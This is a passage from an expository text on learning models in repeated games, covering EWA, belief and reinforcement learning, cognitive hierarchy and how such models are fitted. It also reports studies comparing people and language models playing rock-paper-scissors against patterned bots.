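- φ controls forgetting. A low φ may reflect poor memory, but it may also be a sensible choice by a player who believes that the opponent is changing.
- κ controls how attractions grow. At 0 they are weighted averages of payoffs, so they stay within the range of the payoffs. At 1 they are running totals and can become much larger, which makes a player settle more firmly on one move.
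- λ is the sensitivity to attractions. At 0 all moves are equally likely, and at very high values the player almost always picks the move with the highest attraction.
- N(0), the initial experience, sets how strongly the starting attractions resist new evidence, much as a prior does in Bayesian updating.

Particular settings recover the older models:

| Model | δ | κ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement by running totals | 0 | 1 | any |
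| Reinforcement by averages | 0 | 0 | any |
| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | 0 | any |
| Ordinary fictitious play | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cournot best response | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A model without beliefs can reproduce fictitious play because the average of past forgone payoffs always equals the expected payoff under beliefs based on past frequencies. Suppose an opponent played rock, rock and paper. Paper would have earned 3, 3 and 0 points in those rounds, an average of 2. A fictitious player who expects rock two thirds of the time and paper one third also calculates 3 × 2/3 = 2. A good fit to fictitious play therefore doesn't prove that a player, human or artificial, represents the opponent at all.

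### One update by hand

Suppose a player starts with attractions of zero and N(0) = 1, then plays rock against paper. The payoffs are again 3 for a win, 0 for a tie and -1 for a loss. The parameters are φ = 0.9, κ = 0 and λ = 1. The new experience weight is 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9.

The old attractions are zero, so only the latest payoffs matter. Rock lost, so its attraction becomes -1/1.9 = -0.53. If the player ignores forgone payoffs, the attractions of paper and scissors stay at zero. If the player counts them fully, paper's attraction still stays at zero because paper would have tied, but scissors' attraction rises to 3/1.9 = 1.58 because scissors would have won.

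For the logit rule, exp(-0.53) is 0.59, exp(0) is 1 and exp(1.58) is 4.85. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities for the next round:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Forgone payoffs ignored (δ = 0) | 22.8% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Half counted (δ = 0.5) | 15.6% | 26.4% | 58.1% |
| Fully counted (δ = 1) | 9.2% | 15.5% | 75.3% |

A player with δ = 0 has learned only to avoid rock, while one with δ = 1 has learned that scissors beats the opponent's last move.

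If the opponent plays paper again, N rises to 2.71 and, with δ = 1, the attraction of scissors rises to (0.9 × 3 + 3)/2.71 = 2.10. This is an increase of 0.52, compared with 1.58 in the first round. Against an opponent who plays paper forever, the attraction approaches 3 and the player chooses scissors about 94% of the time. If κ were 1, the attraction would approach 30 and the player would choose scissors almost every time.

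Camerer, Ho and Chong subtract the lowest payoff from all payoffs before applying the model, so a loss counts as 0, a tie as 1 and a win as 4. In this example, the subtraction does not affect the probabilities when δ = 1, but when δ = 0, losing with rock leaves all three probabilities at one third because the loss no longer counts as a punishment. Two researchers who fit "reinforcement" to the same choices can therefore get different predictions if they scale the payoffs differently.

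### What people's choices support

In three sets of experimental data, Camerer and Ho generally estimated δ at around 0.5 and φ between 0.8 and 1. They mostly rejected both special cases in favour of the combined model, although belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The working paper, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), found that reinforcement models often fitted the estimation data better than belief models but predicted the remaining data worse.

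An intermediate δ can explain a result from a coordination experiment that fictitious play with a logit rule does not. Groups of seven chose numbers from 1 to 14, and each person's payoff depended on their own choice and the group's median. The game has one equilibrium at 3 and another at 12 that pays about twice as much. People's choices clustered more tightly around 12 than around 3. Fictitious play with a logit rule predicts an equal spread around both, because it depends only on payoff differences, and missing by one number loses the same amount at either equilibrium. EWA can produce the tighter cluster because players with δ below 1 give extra weight to the payoff they actually received, which favors the number they chose more strongly where payoffs are larger.

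No single set of parameters fits people in general. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, note that published estimates of δ range from 0 to 0.94, depending on the game. In games like rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play is random, estimates of δ and κ are often close to zero, and reinforcement predicts about as well as full EWA. Camerer and colleagues mention that the estimates of δ in such games may be too low if researchers treated players who differ from one another as identical.

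Two EWA players don't necessarily settle into equilibrium. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) works out when they do in games with two moves per player. When one player wants to match the other's move and the other wants to avoid a match, fictitious play converges to the equilibrium, but Cournot best response makes the players cycle. EWA players between these two extremes also cycle, or move chaotically, if they switch quickly enough. A pair can therefore fail to converge because both players adapt too readily.

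### Detecting a change of strategy

A fixed φ works poorly when an opponent plays one way for a long time and then switches, because a high value makes the player slow to notice the switch and a low value discards useful evidence before it. Self-tuning EWA replaces φ, δ and κ with functions of the history, which leaves only λ to estimate. *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* (2007) found that it predicts behaviour in new games as well as EWA does.

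The most important function is a change detector. Let hₖ be the share of all rounds so far in which the opponent played move k, and let rₖ be 1 for the latest move and 0 for the others. The detector calculates a surprise index and sets the forgetting factor from it:

S = Σₖ (hₖ - rₖ)², φ = 1 - S/2.

Suppose that an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. The overall shares are then 0.9 and 0.1, S is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and φ drops to 0.19. If the defections continue, φ is 0.33 in round 11 and 0.44 in round 12. After these three rounds, the first nine retain less than 3% of their earlier weight, compared with 73% under a constant φ of 0.9. (In practice, Camerer and colleagues smooth φ slightly, especially in the early rounds.)

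The detector can't distinguish a real change from a slip, though. If the opponent defects by mistake in round 10 and then cooperates again, the player has already cut the weight on past experience by four fifths.

In games where equilibrium play is random, a single new move shouldn't count as a surprise, so the detector compares each move's long-run share with its share of the last few rounds (three in rock-paper-scissors). This comparison ignores the order of moves. An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors produces equal shares in both windows, so the surprise is zero. If the opponent then reverses the cycle, the detector registers only a small, brief rise in surprise, although every prediction based on the old order is now wrong.

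### Anticipating learners and teaching them

The players in all these models learn only from past rounds and do not consider that their opponents are learning too. Camerer and colleagues therefore extended EWA to populations that mix EWA learners with "sophisticated" players, who forecast what the learners will do next and respond to that forecast. In the beauty contest, where the chosen numbers fall from round to round, a sophisticated player aims below the number that would have won last time.

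An estimated 24% of inexperienced players were sophisticated, compared with 77% of people playing a second series of ten rounds. Sophisticated players also appeared to underestimate how many others were like them. By the same estimates, they believed the share was 0% in the first series and 41% in the second.

When the same players meet repeatedly, a sophisticated player can also use forecasts to decide when to accept a lower payoff now in order to influence what the other player learns. Camerer and colleagues call this strategic teaching. They tested it on a lending game in which a borrower faces a series of eight lenders, each of whom can see what happened before. A borrower earns 10 points without a loan, 60 by repaying one and 150 by defaulting. If lenders stop lending after the first default, a borrower who defaults immediately earns 150 + 7 × 10 = 220 points, while one who repays seven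 times and defaults on the last loan earns 7 × 60 + 150 = 570.

An EWA borrower who gives full weight to forgone payoffs would notice after every repayment that defaulting would have earned 90 points more, and would become more likely to default early. A teaching borrower instead uses EWA to predict how lenders will react, adds up the expected payoffs of each possible plan for the remaining rounds, and favours moves that begin plans with high totals. The researchers estimated that 89% of borrowers were teachers.

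The teaching model correctly predicted about 76% of choices in new data, compared with 72% for a rival model based on equilibrium play. The equilibrium model fitted best when 91% of the borrowers with a financial reason to default behaved as if they preferred to repay, so it did not predict the sharp rise in defaults in the last two rounds. The teaching model did. Earlier in the game, borrowers who like repaying make the same choices as those who repay only to keep getting loans.

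### Steps of reasoning

Cognitive hierarchy models assume that people differ in how many steps of "what will they do, given what they think I will do" they take. Players at level 0 choose at random. Players at each higher level respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own, and don't imagine that anyone reasons as deeply as they do. In the version by Camerer and colleagues, the share of players at level K is

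f(K) = e^(-τ) τᴷ / K!,

where τ is the average number of steps. At τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player rescales the shares of the two lower levels and expects to face level 0 with probability 40% and level 1 with probability 60%. Values of τ between 1 and 2 fit many one-shot games reasonably well.

Asking people to predict an opponent's move can change how they play. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which one option paid 60 points for certain and another paid 80 or 10, depending on the opponent. The opponent's clearly better move gave the player 80. Without a prompt, 70% of players took the safe option. When experimenters first asked what the opponent would do, 70% took the risky one. The researchers interpret the question as adding one step to everyone's reasoning. Predicting first also helped GPT-4 in the coordination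 game, though not necessarily for the same reason.

The cognitive hierarchy model is designed for one-shot games, where players have no history to learn from. Influence play incorporates second-order beliefs into repeated games. *The social brain* describes how this approach tracks how a player's own actions influence the opponent. Researchers have studied it mainly in the inspection game, in which an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns points by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer doesn't.

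In a simplified form, an employee who believes that the employer will inspect with probability p revises that belief to

p + η(e - p) + ω(m - q).

Here e is 1 if the employer has just inspected and 0 otherwise, and m is 1 if the employee has just shirked and 0 otherwise. q is the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer assigned to shirking. The η term is ordinary learning about the employer, and the ω term accounts for what the employer has just learned about the employee.

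Suppose p and q are both 0.5, η is 0.2, and the employee shirks without being caught. A reinforcement learner shirks again because shirking was rewarded. A fictitious player lowers p to 0.4 and also shirks again. An influence player with ω = 0.3 instead raises p to 0.5 - 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.55. The employer has now seen shirking and is more likely to inspect, so the employee switches to work.

*Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* treats alternation as a sign of influence play. Among the 67 people who played Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, influence play fitted choices better than reinforcement learning or fictitious play, and players with a higher second-order weight switched more often and earned more. But a player who alternates out of habit would also switch often, so switching alone is weak evidence that a player is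 reasoning about the employer.

### Tracking how deeply the opponent reasons

Influence play always uses the same number of reasoning steps. If the opponent uses fewer or more, the player has to work out how many. The Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment model (CHASE) describes how a person might do this. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three parts: players track which moves the opponent has favoured recently, work out what an opponent at each level of reasoning would do, and use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the opponent's level.

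*Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* describes a model in which a level-0 player repeats their own recent habits, a level-1 player responds to the other player's habits, and a level-2 player responds to what a level-1 player would do. If Sally and Anne have both favoured paper recently in rock-paper-scissors, a level-0 Sally will probably play paper. At level 1, she expects Anne to play paper and chooses scissors. At level 2, she expects Anne to respond to her paper habit with scissors, so she plays rock.

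Anne starts with equal beliefs about the three levels and assumes that each gives its predicted move a probability of 80% and the other two moves 10% each. If Sally plays rock, Anne's belief in level 2 rises from 33% to 80%. If the habits stay the same and Sally plays rock again, it rises to 97%. Anne weighs the levels' predictions by these beliefs and responds with paper. If Anne had been favouring rock, levels 0 and 1 would both have predicted paper from Sally, so seeing her play paper would not have helped Anne tell those two levels apart.

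Each player also has a limit on how deeply they can reason, and a separate noise parameter determines how strongly a move shifts their beliefs. Researchers can therefore use CHASE to tell whether a player adapts poorly because they can't reason deeply enough to beat the opponent or because they are slow to identify the opponent's level.

Buergi and colleagues collected choices from 553 people playing several variants of rock-paper-scissors. CHASE explained these choices better than reinforcement, fictitious play, EWA and influence play did. Against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time, about four in five participants identified the correct levels, although scores fell as the programs became more sophisticated. The researchers built the programs from a simplified version of CHASE, which could favour the model, but CHASE also explained choices best when people played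 each other. Its success in these games may not carry over to games where players' interests partly agree.

People may also apply such reasoning only when they believe their opponent is reasoning about them. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, had people play against artificial agents that formed recursive beliefs. Participants who thought they were playing each other won against the sophisticated agents, while those who thought they were gambling in a casino lost to them. A model that fits a person's play under one description of a task may therefore fit it badly under another.

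### What standard EWA misses about a regular opponent

Standard EWA suits experiments that give players a new opponent every round. It attaches attractions to single moves, such as "rock" or "defect", rather than to plans such as "cooperate as long as the opponent does". *Towards a taxonomy* (2021) likewise analyses EWA players who use only single-round strategies. This limitation matters little when opponents change every round, because no opponent stays long enough to retaliate or to have a pattern worth learning. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they keep the same partners, usually in ways that earn the group more, and that purely adaptive models ignore this.

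Weighted fictitious play with any φ below 1 doesn't learn to beat an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Suppose the opponent's last three moves were paper, scissors and then rock. Because the model gives recent moves more weight, it assigns the highest probability to rock and the lowest to paper, but paper comes next. Scissors would win, but the model gives it the lowest expected payoff of the three and chooses paper, which ties. The same happens every round, so more experience doesn't help. CHASE also has difficulty, since an opponent that follows a fixed cycle doesn't consistently match any of its levels.

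EWA can also do badly against tit-for-tat because, like ordinary regret, it does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to a different move. When both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation earns 3 points, and EWA credits defection with 5δ, because defection would have earned 5 against a cooperator. Steady cooperation therefore reinforces itself only if δ is below 0.6. A player with a typical δ of 0.5 can keep cooperating, but one who counts forgone payoffs fully (δ = 1) will drift into defection and end up with 1 point a round instead of 3.

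A contextual version of EWA can fix the first problem. It keeps separate attractions for different recent situations, so it can learn that paper follows rock. But modeling a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for the sake of later rounds also requires the forward planning in the teaching model.

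## How learning models are fitted to play and checked

A learning model such as EWA assigns probabilities to a player's next move, using parameters that nobody can observe. Researchers estimate the parameters from some of the player's choices, then test whether the model predicts the others. The procedure is the same for people and language models, though some of its faults matter more for one than for the other.

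### From choices to a likelihood

The rock-paper-scissors player from the worked example of EWA starts with attractions of zero and now faces an opponent who plays paper every round. The parameters are again φ = 0.9, κ = 0, λ = 1 and N(0) = 1, and the player counts forgone payoffs fully (δ = 1). The table shows six invented choices and the probability of each under EWA and under random play.

| Round | Choice | EWA | Random play |
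|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | Scissors | 75.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | Paper | 10.3% | 33.3% |
| 4 | Scissors | 88.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | Scissors | 89.7% | 33.3% |
| 6 | Scissors | 90.7% | 33.3% |

The likelihood is the probability of the whole sequence, with each factor calculated from the history up to that round:

L = P(a₁ | h₁) × P(a₂ | h₂) × ... × P(a₆ | h₆).

The product of the probabilities is 0.0185 for EWA and 0.0014 for random play, so the choices are about 13.5 times as probable under EWA. Over hundreds of rounds such products become too small to handle, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives -3.99 for EWA and -6.59 for random play. Dividing each sum by the number of choices and undoing the logarithm gives a typical probability per choice, 51% for EWA and 33% for random play. Wang and colleagues score their models with this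 kind of normalised likelihood.

A single surprising choice can reverse the result. EWA gave rock a probability of 2.7% in round 6. If the player had chosen rock, random play would have had 2.4 times the likelihood of EWA.

Random play is also a weak baseline. A player who ignores the opponent and throws scissors two thirds of the time, and each other move one sixth of the time, would produce the observed sequence with probability 0.0055. The probability under EWA is only 3.4 times as high. Language models often favour one label, so comparing EWA with a fixed habit is more informative for them than comparing it with chance.

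In practice researchers don't know λ in advance. Maximum likelihood estimation tries different values and keeps the one that makes the observed choices most probable:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.0014 | 0.0126 | 0.0185 | 0.0108 | 0.0045 |

The best-fitting value of λ is just under 1. With only six choices, though, λ = 0.5 fits almost as well, so the estimate is very uncertain. For the full model, a computer searches over all the parameters at once.

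With many players, a researcher can fit each one separately, which leaves few choices per estimate, or pool everyone and fit a single set of parameters. Hierarchical Bayesian estimation is a compromise that assumes each player's parameters come from a group distribution and estimates the players and the group together. Suppose one player's own choices give an estimate of δ = 0.9 with a standard error of 0.2, while δ in the group averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both distributions are normal, the two values get weights of 1/0.2² = 25 and 1/0.1² = 100, so the player's estimate becomes their weighted average, 0.58. Sohail and colleagues fitted people and language models this way, with a separate group for each language model and prompt type.

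### Predicting choices left out of the fit

Extra parameters can improve a model's fit just by matching noise in the data. A good fit doesn't guarantee good predictions, as Camerer and Ho found with reinforcement models.

Information criteria correct for this without setting any data aside. Akaike's criterion is 2k - 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and a lower score is better. In the example, EWA with only λ fitted scores 10.0 and random play scores 13.2. Fitting all five parameters without improving the likelihood would raise EWA's score to 18.0, which is worse than random play. The criterion is meant for much larger samples than the six choices here. Sohail and colleagues use the leave-one-out information criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict each observation if it were fitted to all the others.

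Cross-validation tests a fitted rule on data that the researcher has set aside, and the difficulty of the test depends on which data those are. Predicting the missing rounds of a game is easier than predicting how a new player will act, and predicting play in a new game is harder still. When the players are language models, a researcher can easily make the test too lenient by accident. If the same model plays the same program twenty times and the researcher holds out ten of the games, those ten may be close copies of the others. Holding out every game against one program gives a better idea of how well the fitted rule would predict play against an unfamiliar opponent.

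Even a perfect learning model can't predict a partly random player every time, so a low score alone doesn't show that the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore also fitted a recurrent neural network, which can capture almost any regularity in a sequence but is hard to interpret. Their version of EWA was already flexible, with separate attractions for each of the 81 possible combinations of moves in the last two rounds. If the network still predicts much better than EWA, the player is doing something systematic that EWA leaves out. This is more likely with language models, because economists built these learning rules to explain people.

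### Recovering known parameters and rules

A model can predict choices well even if its fitted parameters are wrong. To test whether fitting recovers the right values, researchers simulate players with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the results with the originals.

Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, used simulations to test how well EWA's parameters can be estimated. The estimates were seriously biased with 30 to 50 rounds, which they describe as a usual length for experiments. They left N(0) and one other parameter out of the simulations because they couldn't estimate either with reasonable precision.

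One reason is that different parameter values can produce the same predictions. For example, if two players start with zero attractions and have φ = 0.9, a player with κ = 0, λ = 1 and N(0) = 10 chooses every move with the same probability as one with κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and N(0) = 1, even though the first averages past payoffs and the second adds them up. The first player's N stays at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and each of its attractions is a tenth of the second player's. Its λ is ten times as large, which cancels the difference. Cabrales and García-Fontes point out that a milder form of the problem arises whenever N settles down during a game.

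Another reason is lack of variation. In a simple game, a fast learner finds the best move early and repeats it, and a long run of identical choices contains almost no information about how the player learned. The small language models that nearly always picked the first-listed option would cause the same problem. A fitting program would still produce a value of δ for them, but that value would mean very little. James and Reagle, in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for such weak points by measuring how much each EWA parameter changed the attractions of simulated bidders when the random draws stayed the same.

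Model recovery applies the same idea to whole rules. Researchers simulate players who use reinforcement, fictitious play and other rules, fit every candidate rule to every simulated player, and count how often the true rule fits best. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, used this approach to test four published methods for identifying learning rules, and all four had difficulty telling the rules apart. A finding such as "these players use EWA" is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers have shown that their design could have produced a different answer.

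Researchers can also collect other kinds of evidence, such as by asking players what they expect the opponent to do. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon gathered additional data in an experiment and found support for the idea that people change their decision rule as they play. A language model that analyzes its opponent from scratch each round could change rules too, and a single set of parameters for the whole game would then describe an average of several rules.

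Researchers can avoid part of the problem with language models by giving them the same history repeatedly. In the EWA example, after rock has lost to paper, the probability of scissors is 38.6% if the player ignores forgone payoffs and 75.3% if the player counts them fully. A person makes that choice once, but a researcher can query a language model 100 times with the same prompt. This would estimate the model's probability of scissors with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the two values. The researcher still has to find a history for which the rules predict different probabilities, because more samples don't help when the predictions are the same.

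### Letting the fitted model play

To calculate a likelihood, researchers give the learning model the player's real history in every round. With that history, a model can predict the next choice quite well even if it would never produce anything like the whole game on its own. Researchers can also let the fitted model play from the start, building on its own simulated choices, and compare the result with the data. Sohail and colleagues test both one-step prediction, which they call predictive accuracy, and full simulation, which they call generative accuracy.

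*A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (Erev, Ert and Roth, 2010) shows that a rule can predict single choices well but miss what players have learned about the payoffs. In groups of four, 120 students repeatedly decided whether to enter a risky market that paid less the more people entered. They repeated their previous choice in 75% of rounds and chose the option that would have paid best in the previous round in 67%. Predicting that students will repeat their last choice is therefore more accurate than predicting that they will switch to whatever would have just paid best. But a simulated player who switches at random a quarter of the time enters half the time in every game, while the students' entry rates in the second half of play ranged from 24% to 94% depending on the game.

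Simulations can also overstate how well a model fits. Camerer and colleagues warn that a model may match the overall frequency of each move but not how moves depend on the history. A study of adaptation should therefore compare simulated and actual play on statistics such as the rate of switching after a loss, or the win rate early and late in the game.

### How well the models predict people

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium requires random play, and added one of their own. They predicted play in each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a reinforcement model with one parameter predicted play better than equilibrium did.

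Earlier experimenters had happened to choose those games, and equilibrium did much worse in some experimenters' games than in others'. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, therefore drew 40 games at random. In each game, two players had two moves each, and one of them won a fixed prize every round. Fixed pairs played a game for 500 rounds. The researchers fitted the models to 30 of the games and predicted how often people would choose each move in the other 10.

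They express accuracy as an "equivalent number of observations", the number of pairs one would have to watch playing a game before their average predicted a new pair as well as the model does. It is

S² / (M - S²),

where S² is the variance between people in the same position and M is the model's mean squared error. Over all 500 rounds, reinforcement was worth 13.6 pairs, EWA 8.7 and equilibrium 0.79, so watching a single pair predicted the next pair better than equilibrium did. EWA had fitted the first 30 games best of all, but several simpler models predicted the new games slightly better.

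When a model predicts well, a small change in its error changes the score a lot. For the first 100 rounds, the reinforcement model scored 0.03204/(0.03290 - 0.03204) = 37, but an error 1.5% larger would have lowered the score to about 24. The score also depends on how much players differ, as Erev and colleagues note, which limits its use for language models. Repeated runs of one language model may vary little and cost little, so a few extra runs could predict the next run better than any learning model. In that case, a learning model is more useful for explaining the play or for predicting games that nobody has run.

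Camerer and colleagues report results for seven kinds of game, from beauty contests to patent races. They fitted the models to the choices of 70% of the people and predicted all the choices of the other 30%. The table shows the results when all games shared the same parameters except the sensitivity λ. The last row is quantal response equilibrium, which involves no learning. It is a version of Nash equilibrium in which players make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more.

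| Model | Choices predicted correctly | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning EWA | 51% | -6,852 |
| EWA | 49% | -7,100 |
| Reinforcement | 46% | -9,128 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 40% | -7,935 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 36% | -9,037 |

The reinforcement model predicted many more choices correctly than fictitious play but had a much worse log-likelihood, because it gave very low probabilities to some moves people made. Which model is better depends on whether confident mistakes matter.

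Results differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. In games where equilibrium play is random, such as rock-paper-scissors, self-tuning EWA and EWA each predicted 36% of choices and quantal response equilibrium 35%, compared with 21% for guessing. So for people, learning models add least to a static description in these games. The result was similar in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game, where influence play, the best model of the people, had a log-predictive score only 60 points above that of a player who doesn't learn (the standard error was about 26). Over roughly 10,000 choices, that difference raises the typical probability given to the choice a person made from 54.1% to 54.4%.

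Open competitions are a harder test of the models, because the people who build them can't tune them to the test data. Erev, Ert and Roth published the results of their market experiment and invited other researchers to predict the results of a second one with new games and new participants. In the best of their own baseline models, people rely on small samples of past rounds and tend to repeat themselves unless something surprising happens. In an earlier competition on individual decisions, the winning program also relied on remembered instances, and instance-based models clearly outperformed reinforcement and fictitious play. Instance-based rules seem worth trying on language models too, whose prompts often list past rounds one by one, but EWA can't represent such rules because it reduces the past to one number per move.

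### Players who differ

When researchers fit one set of parameters to a varied group of people, they tend to conclude that people learn by reinforcement. Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, found that this bias can be severe, both in comparing the fit of separate models and in estimating the weight of each kind of learning in a hybrid such as EWA.

For example, suppose half of the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, whatever happens, so nobody learns. In the pooled data, a player who has just cooperated cooperates again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, while one who has just defected cooperates with probability 18%. A player's last choice predicts the next one only because it indicates which type the player is, but the pattern looks like reinforcement of moves that paid off. Fictitious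 play uses only the opponent's moves, so it can't capture this pattern and fits worse.

Estimating a distribution of parameters instead of a single set reduces the bias. In Cabrales and García-Fontes's simulations, this removed most or all of the bias even in short games, although they assumed the shape of the distribution and didn't explore every case.

When researchers pool runs from different language models, prompts or orders of the options, each combination may favour a different move. Even runs of one model with identical prompts can drift apart after a few random early choices. Two thousand games by a single language model can be enough to estimate the learning model's parameters very precisely for that language model, without showing anything about how another one will play.

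### Parameters in new games

Estimates of φ vary between games, as estimates of δ do. In the randomly drawn games of Erev and colleagues, the best-fitting values were 0.3 for δ and 0.2 for φ, which is far below Camerer and Ho's values for φ. When Erev and colleagues fixed φ at 1, the best-fitting δ rose to 0.9, and the error on the games used for fitting rose by only about a tenth. The same choices could therefore be classified as mostly reinforcement learning or mostly belief learning, depending on an assumption about memory.

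The seven-game comparison lets us estimate how much worse a model fits when its parameters are assumed to carry over between games. The log-likelihoods that Camerer and colleagues give for each game add up to -6,730 for EWA when every game has its own parameters. When the games share parameters, the total falls by 370 points for EWA, about 600 for fictitious play, and more than 1,700 for reinforcement.

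Self-tuning EWA was designed to fix this fault. Its fit was bound not to worsen in the comparison, because its only free parameter, λ, could still differ between games. Stronger support comes from data that the researchers hadn't used to design the model. They announced at conferences that they would analyse any data sets people sent them. On the first, another beauty contest, self-tuning EWA did worse than EWA and fictitious play but better than reinforcement.

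Changing the prompt can affect a language model's play as much as changing the game. In Goodyear and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's route choices depended heavily on the format of the history, so fitting EWA separately to each format would probably give different parameters for the same model in the same game. The direct test is to fit the parameters under one format and use them to predict choices under another.

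## Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against patterned opponents

In the longest matched comparison of people and language models, both played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 bots. Each bot was a short computer program with a weakness that a player could find in the record of past rounds. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* covers the human games. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues had four language models play the same bots, then searched for the simplest rules that predicted each player's choices.

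### Which patterns people found

*Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (Brockbank, 2023) describes the human experiments in detail. The players were students who took part for course credit. Each faced one bot for the whole game and had ten seconds to choose each move. After every round, the screen showed both moves, the result and the running scores, but players had to remember earlier rounds.

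In the first experiment, 217 students played against the seven nonadaptive bots. In the table below, a bot again "upgrades" when it switches to the move that beats its own last move, and "downgrades" when it switches to the move that its last move beats. Even a player who knows a bot's rule wins only 90% of rounds, because the bots occasionally break their rules, while a player who chooses at random wins a third.

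| What the bot usually does | People's average win rate |
|---|---|
| Upgrades | 66.5% |
| Downgrades | 59–67% |
| Plays the move that beats the player's last move | 59.1% |
| Copies the player's last move | 59–67% |
| Repeats after winning, upgrades after losing, downgrades after a tie | 41.3% |
| Upgrades after winning, downgrades after losing, repeats after a tie | 39.7% |
| Moves according to the last result and its own last change of move | 34.1% |

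People quickly learned to beat the first four bots and kept winning for most of the game. Against the two bots whose moves depended only on the previous round's result, they did not beat chance until the final 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after a tie. They never beat chance against the last bot.

Even the wins after ties may not show that people had learned part of the rule. A player might always throw rock against the bot that repeats after winning, upgrades after losing and downgrades after a tie. After a tie on rock, the bot downgrades to scissors and loses, then upgrades to rock and ties again. Wins and ties alternate until the bot breaks its rule and throws paper, which it then repeats because it is winning. This player wins after almost every tie without knowing anything about the bot, and only has to change moves to escape a losing run. Brockbank suggests that steady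 habits like this could explain the result.

Individual players' results also differed widely from the averages. Against the bot that plays whatever beats the player's previous move, the standard error for 31 players was 3.28 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points between players. If they all had the same chance of winning each round, luck would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points over 300 rounds. Some of them probably found the pattern early, and others may never have found it. Against the hardest bot, the standard deviation was about 4 points, not much more than luck would produce, so there is little sign that even a few players worked out its rule.

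### Bots that look for patterns in the player

Another 192 students played against eight adaptive bots. Each bot counts one kind of regularity in the player's moves, predicts the player's most likely next move and plays the move that beats it. The bots aren't programmed to deviate from this rule, so a player who knew what a bot was counting could beat it in nearly every round.

The simplest bot counts how often the player upgrades, downgrades and repeats. Suppose the counts so far are 10, 5 and 5, and the player has just thrown rock. The bot predicts an upgrade to paper and throws scissors, so the player can win by repeating rock. This works for five rounds, until the player has repeated as often as upgraded and needs a new strategy. More complex bots keep 9 or 27 counts. One keeps separate counts for every combination of the player's last two moves.

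Most people beat the two simplest bots, with 17 of 21 finishing ahead of one and 22 of 26 ahead of the other. Of the three bots with nine counts, people beat one on average and roughly broke even with the other two. All three bots with 27 counts beat people on average. Against the two most successful of these, only 8 of 46 people finished level or ahead.

Brockbank also looked for signs that people changed their habits to suit the bot. Against a bot that tracked how players responded to its last move, people's own moves followed each other in more regular patterns. Against a bot that tracked those patterns, people's moves depended more on the bot's. In simulations, a player who always upgraded, always downgraded or always repeated beat the first bot in about 36% of games, roughly broke even in most of the others, and lost every round in about 10%. A fixed habit would therefore have been risky,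 and Brockbank concludes that people used such habits selectively. The analysis was exploratory, and the simulations didn't explain how people beat the second bot.

### An agent with human-like limits

People who fail to beat a bot may never think of the right rule, may think of it but fail to confirm it, or may know it but fail to work out the winning move. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these explanations by using Hypothetical Minds, an agent built around a language model, to model how people reason about the seven nonadaptive bots. The language model was mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024.

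The agent keeps a record of past rounds. GPT-4o writes hypotheses about the opponent in ordinary language, such as "it counters my previous move", and predicts the next move under each of the five best hypotheses so far. After the round, the agent updates the value V of each hypothesis:

V ← V + 0.3(r - V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and -1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis has a value above 0.7, the agent bases its moves on it and stops generating new ones until the value falls below 0.7 again. Because the bots break their rules in a tenth of rounds, this can happen even to a correct hypothesis. One mistake reduces a value of 1 to 0.4, and the hypothesis then needs two correct predictions to pass 0.7 again.

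The agent won 74–77% of rounds against three of the four simple bots. Like people, it did only modestly better than chance against the two bots that responded to the last result, and no better than chance against the hardest bot. But it did worse than chance against the bot that copies the player's last move, which people beat easily. GPT-4o often misidentified this bot as one that plays whatever beats the player's last move. With Llama 3 instead of GPT-4o, the agent beat the copying bot but struggled against the ones that steadily upgrade or downgrade their moves.

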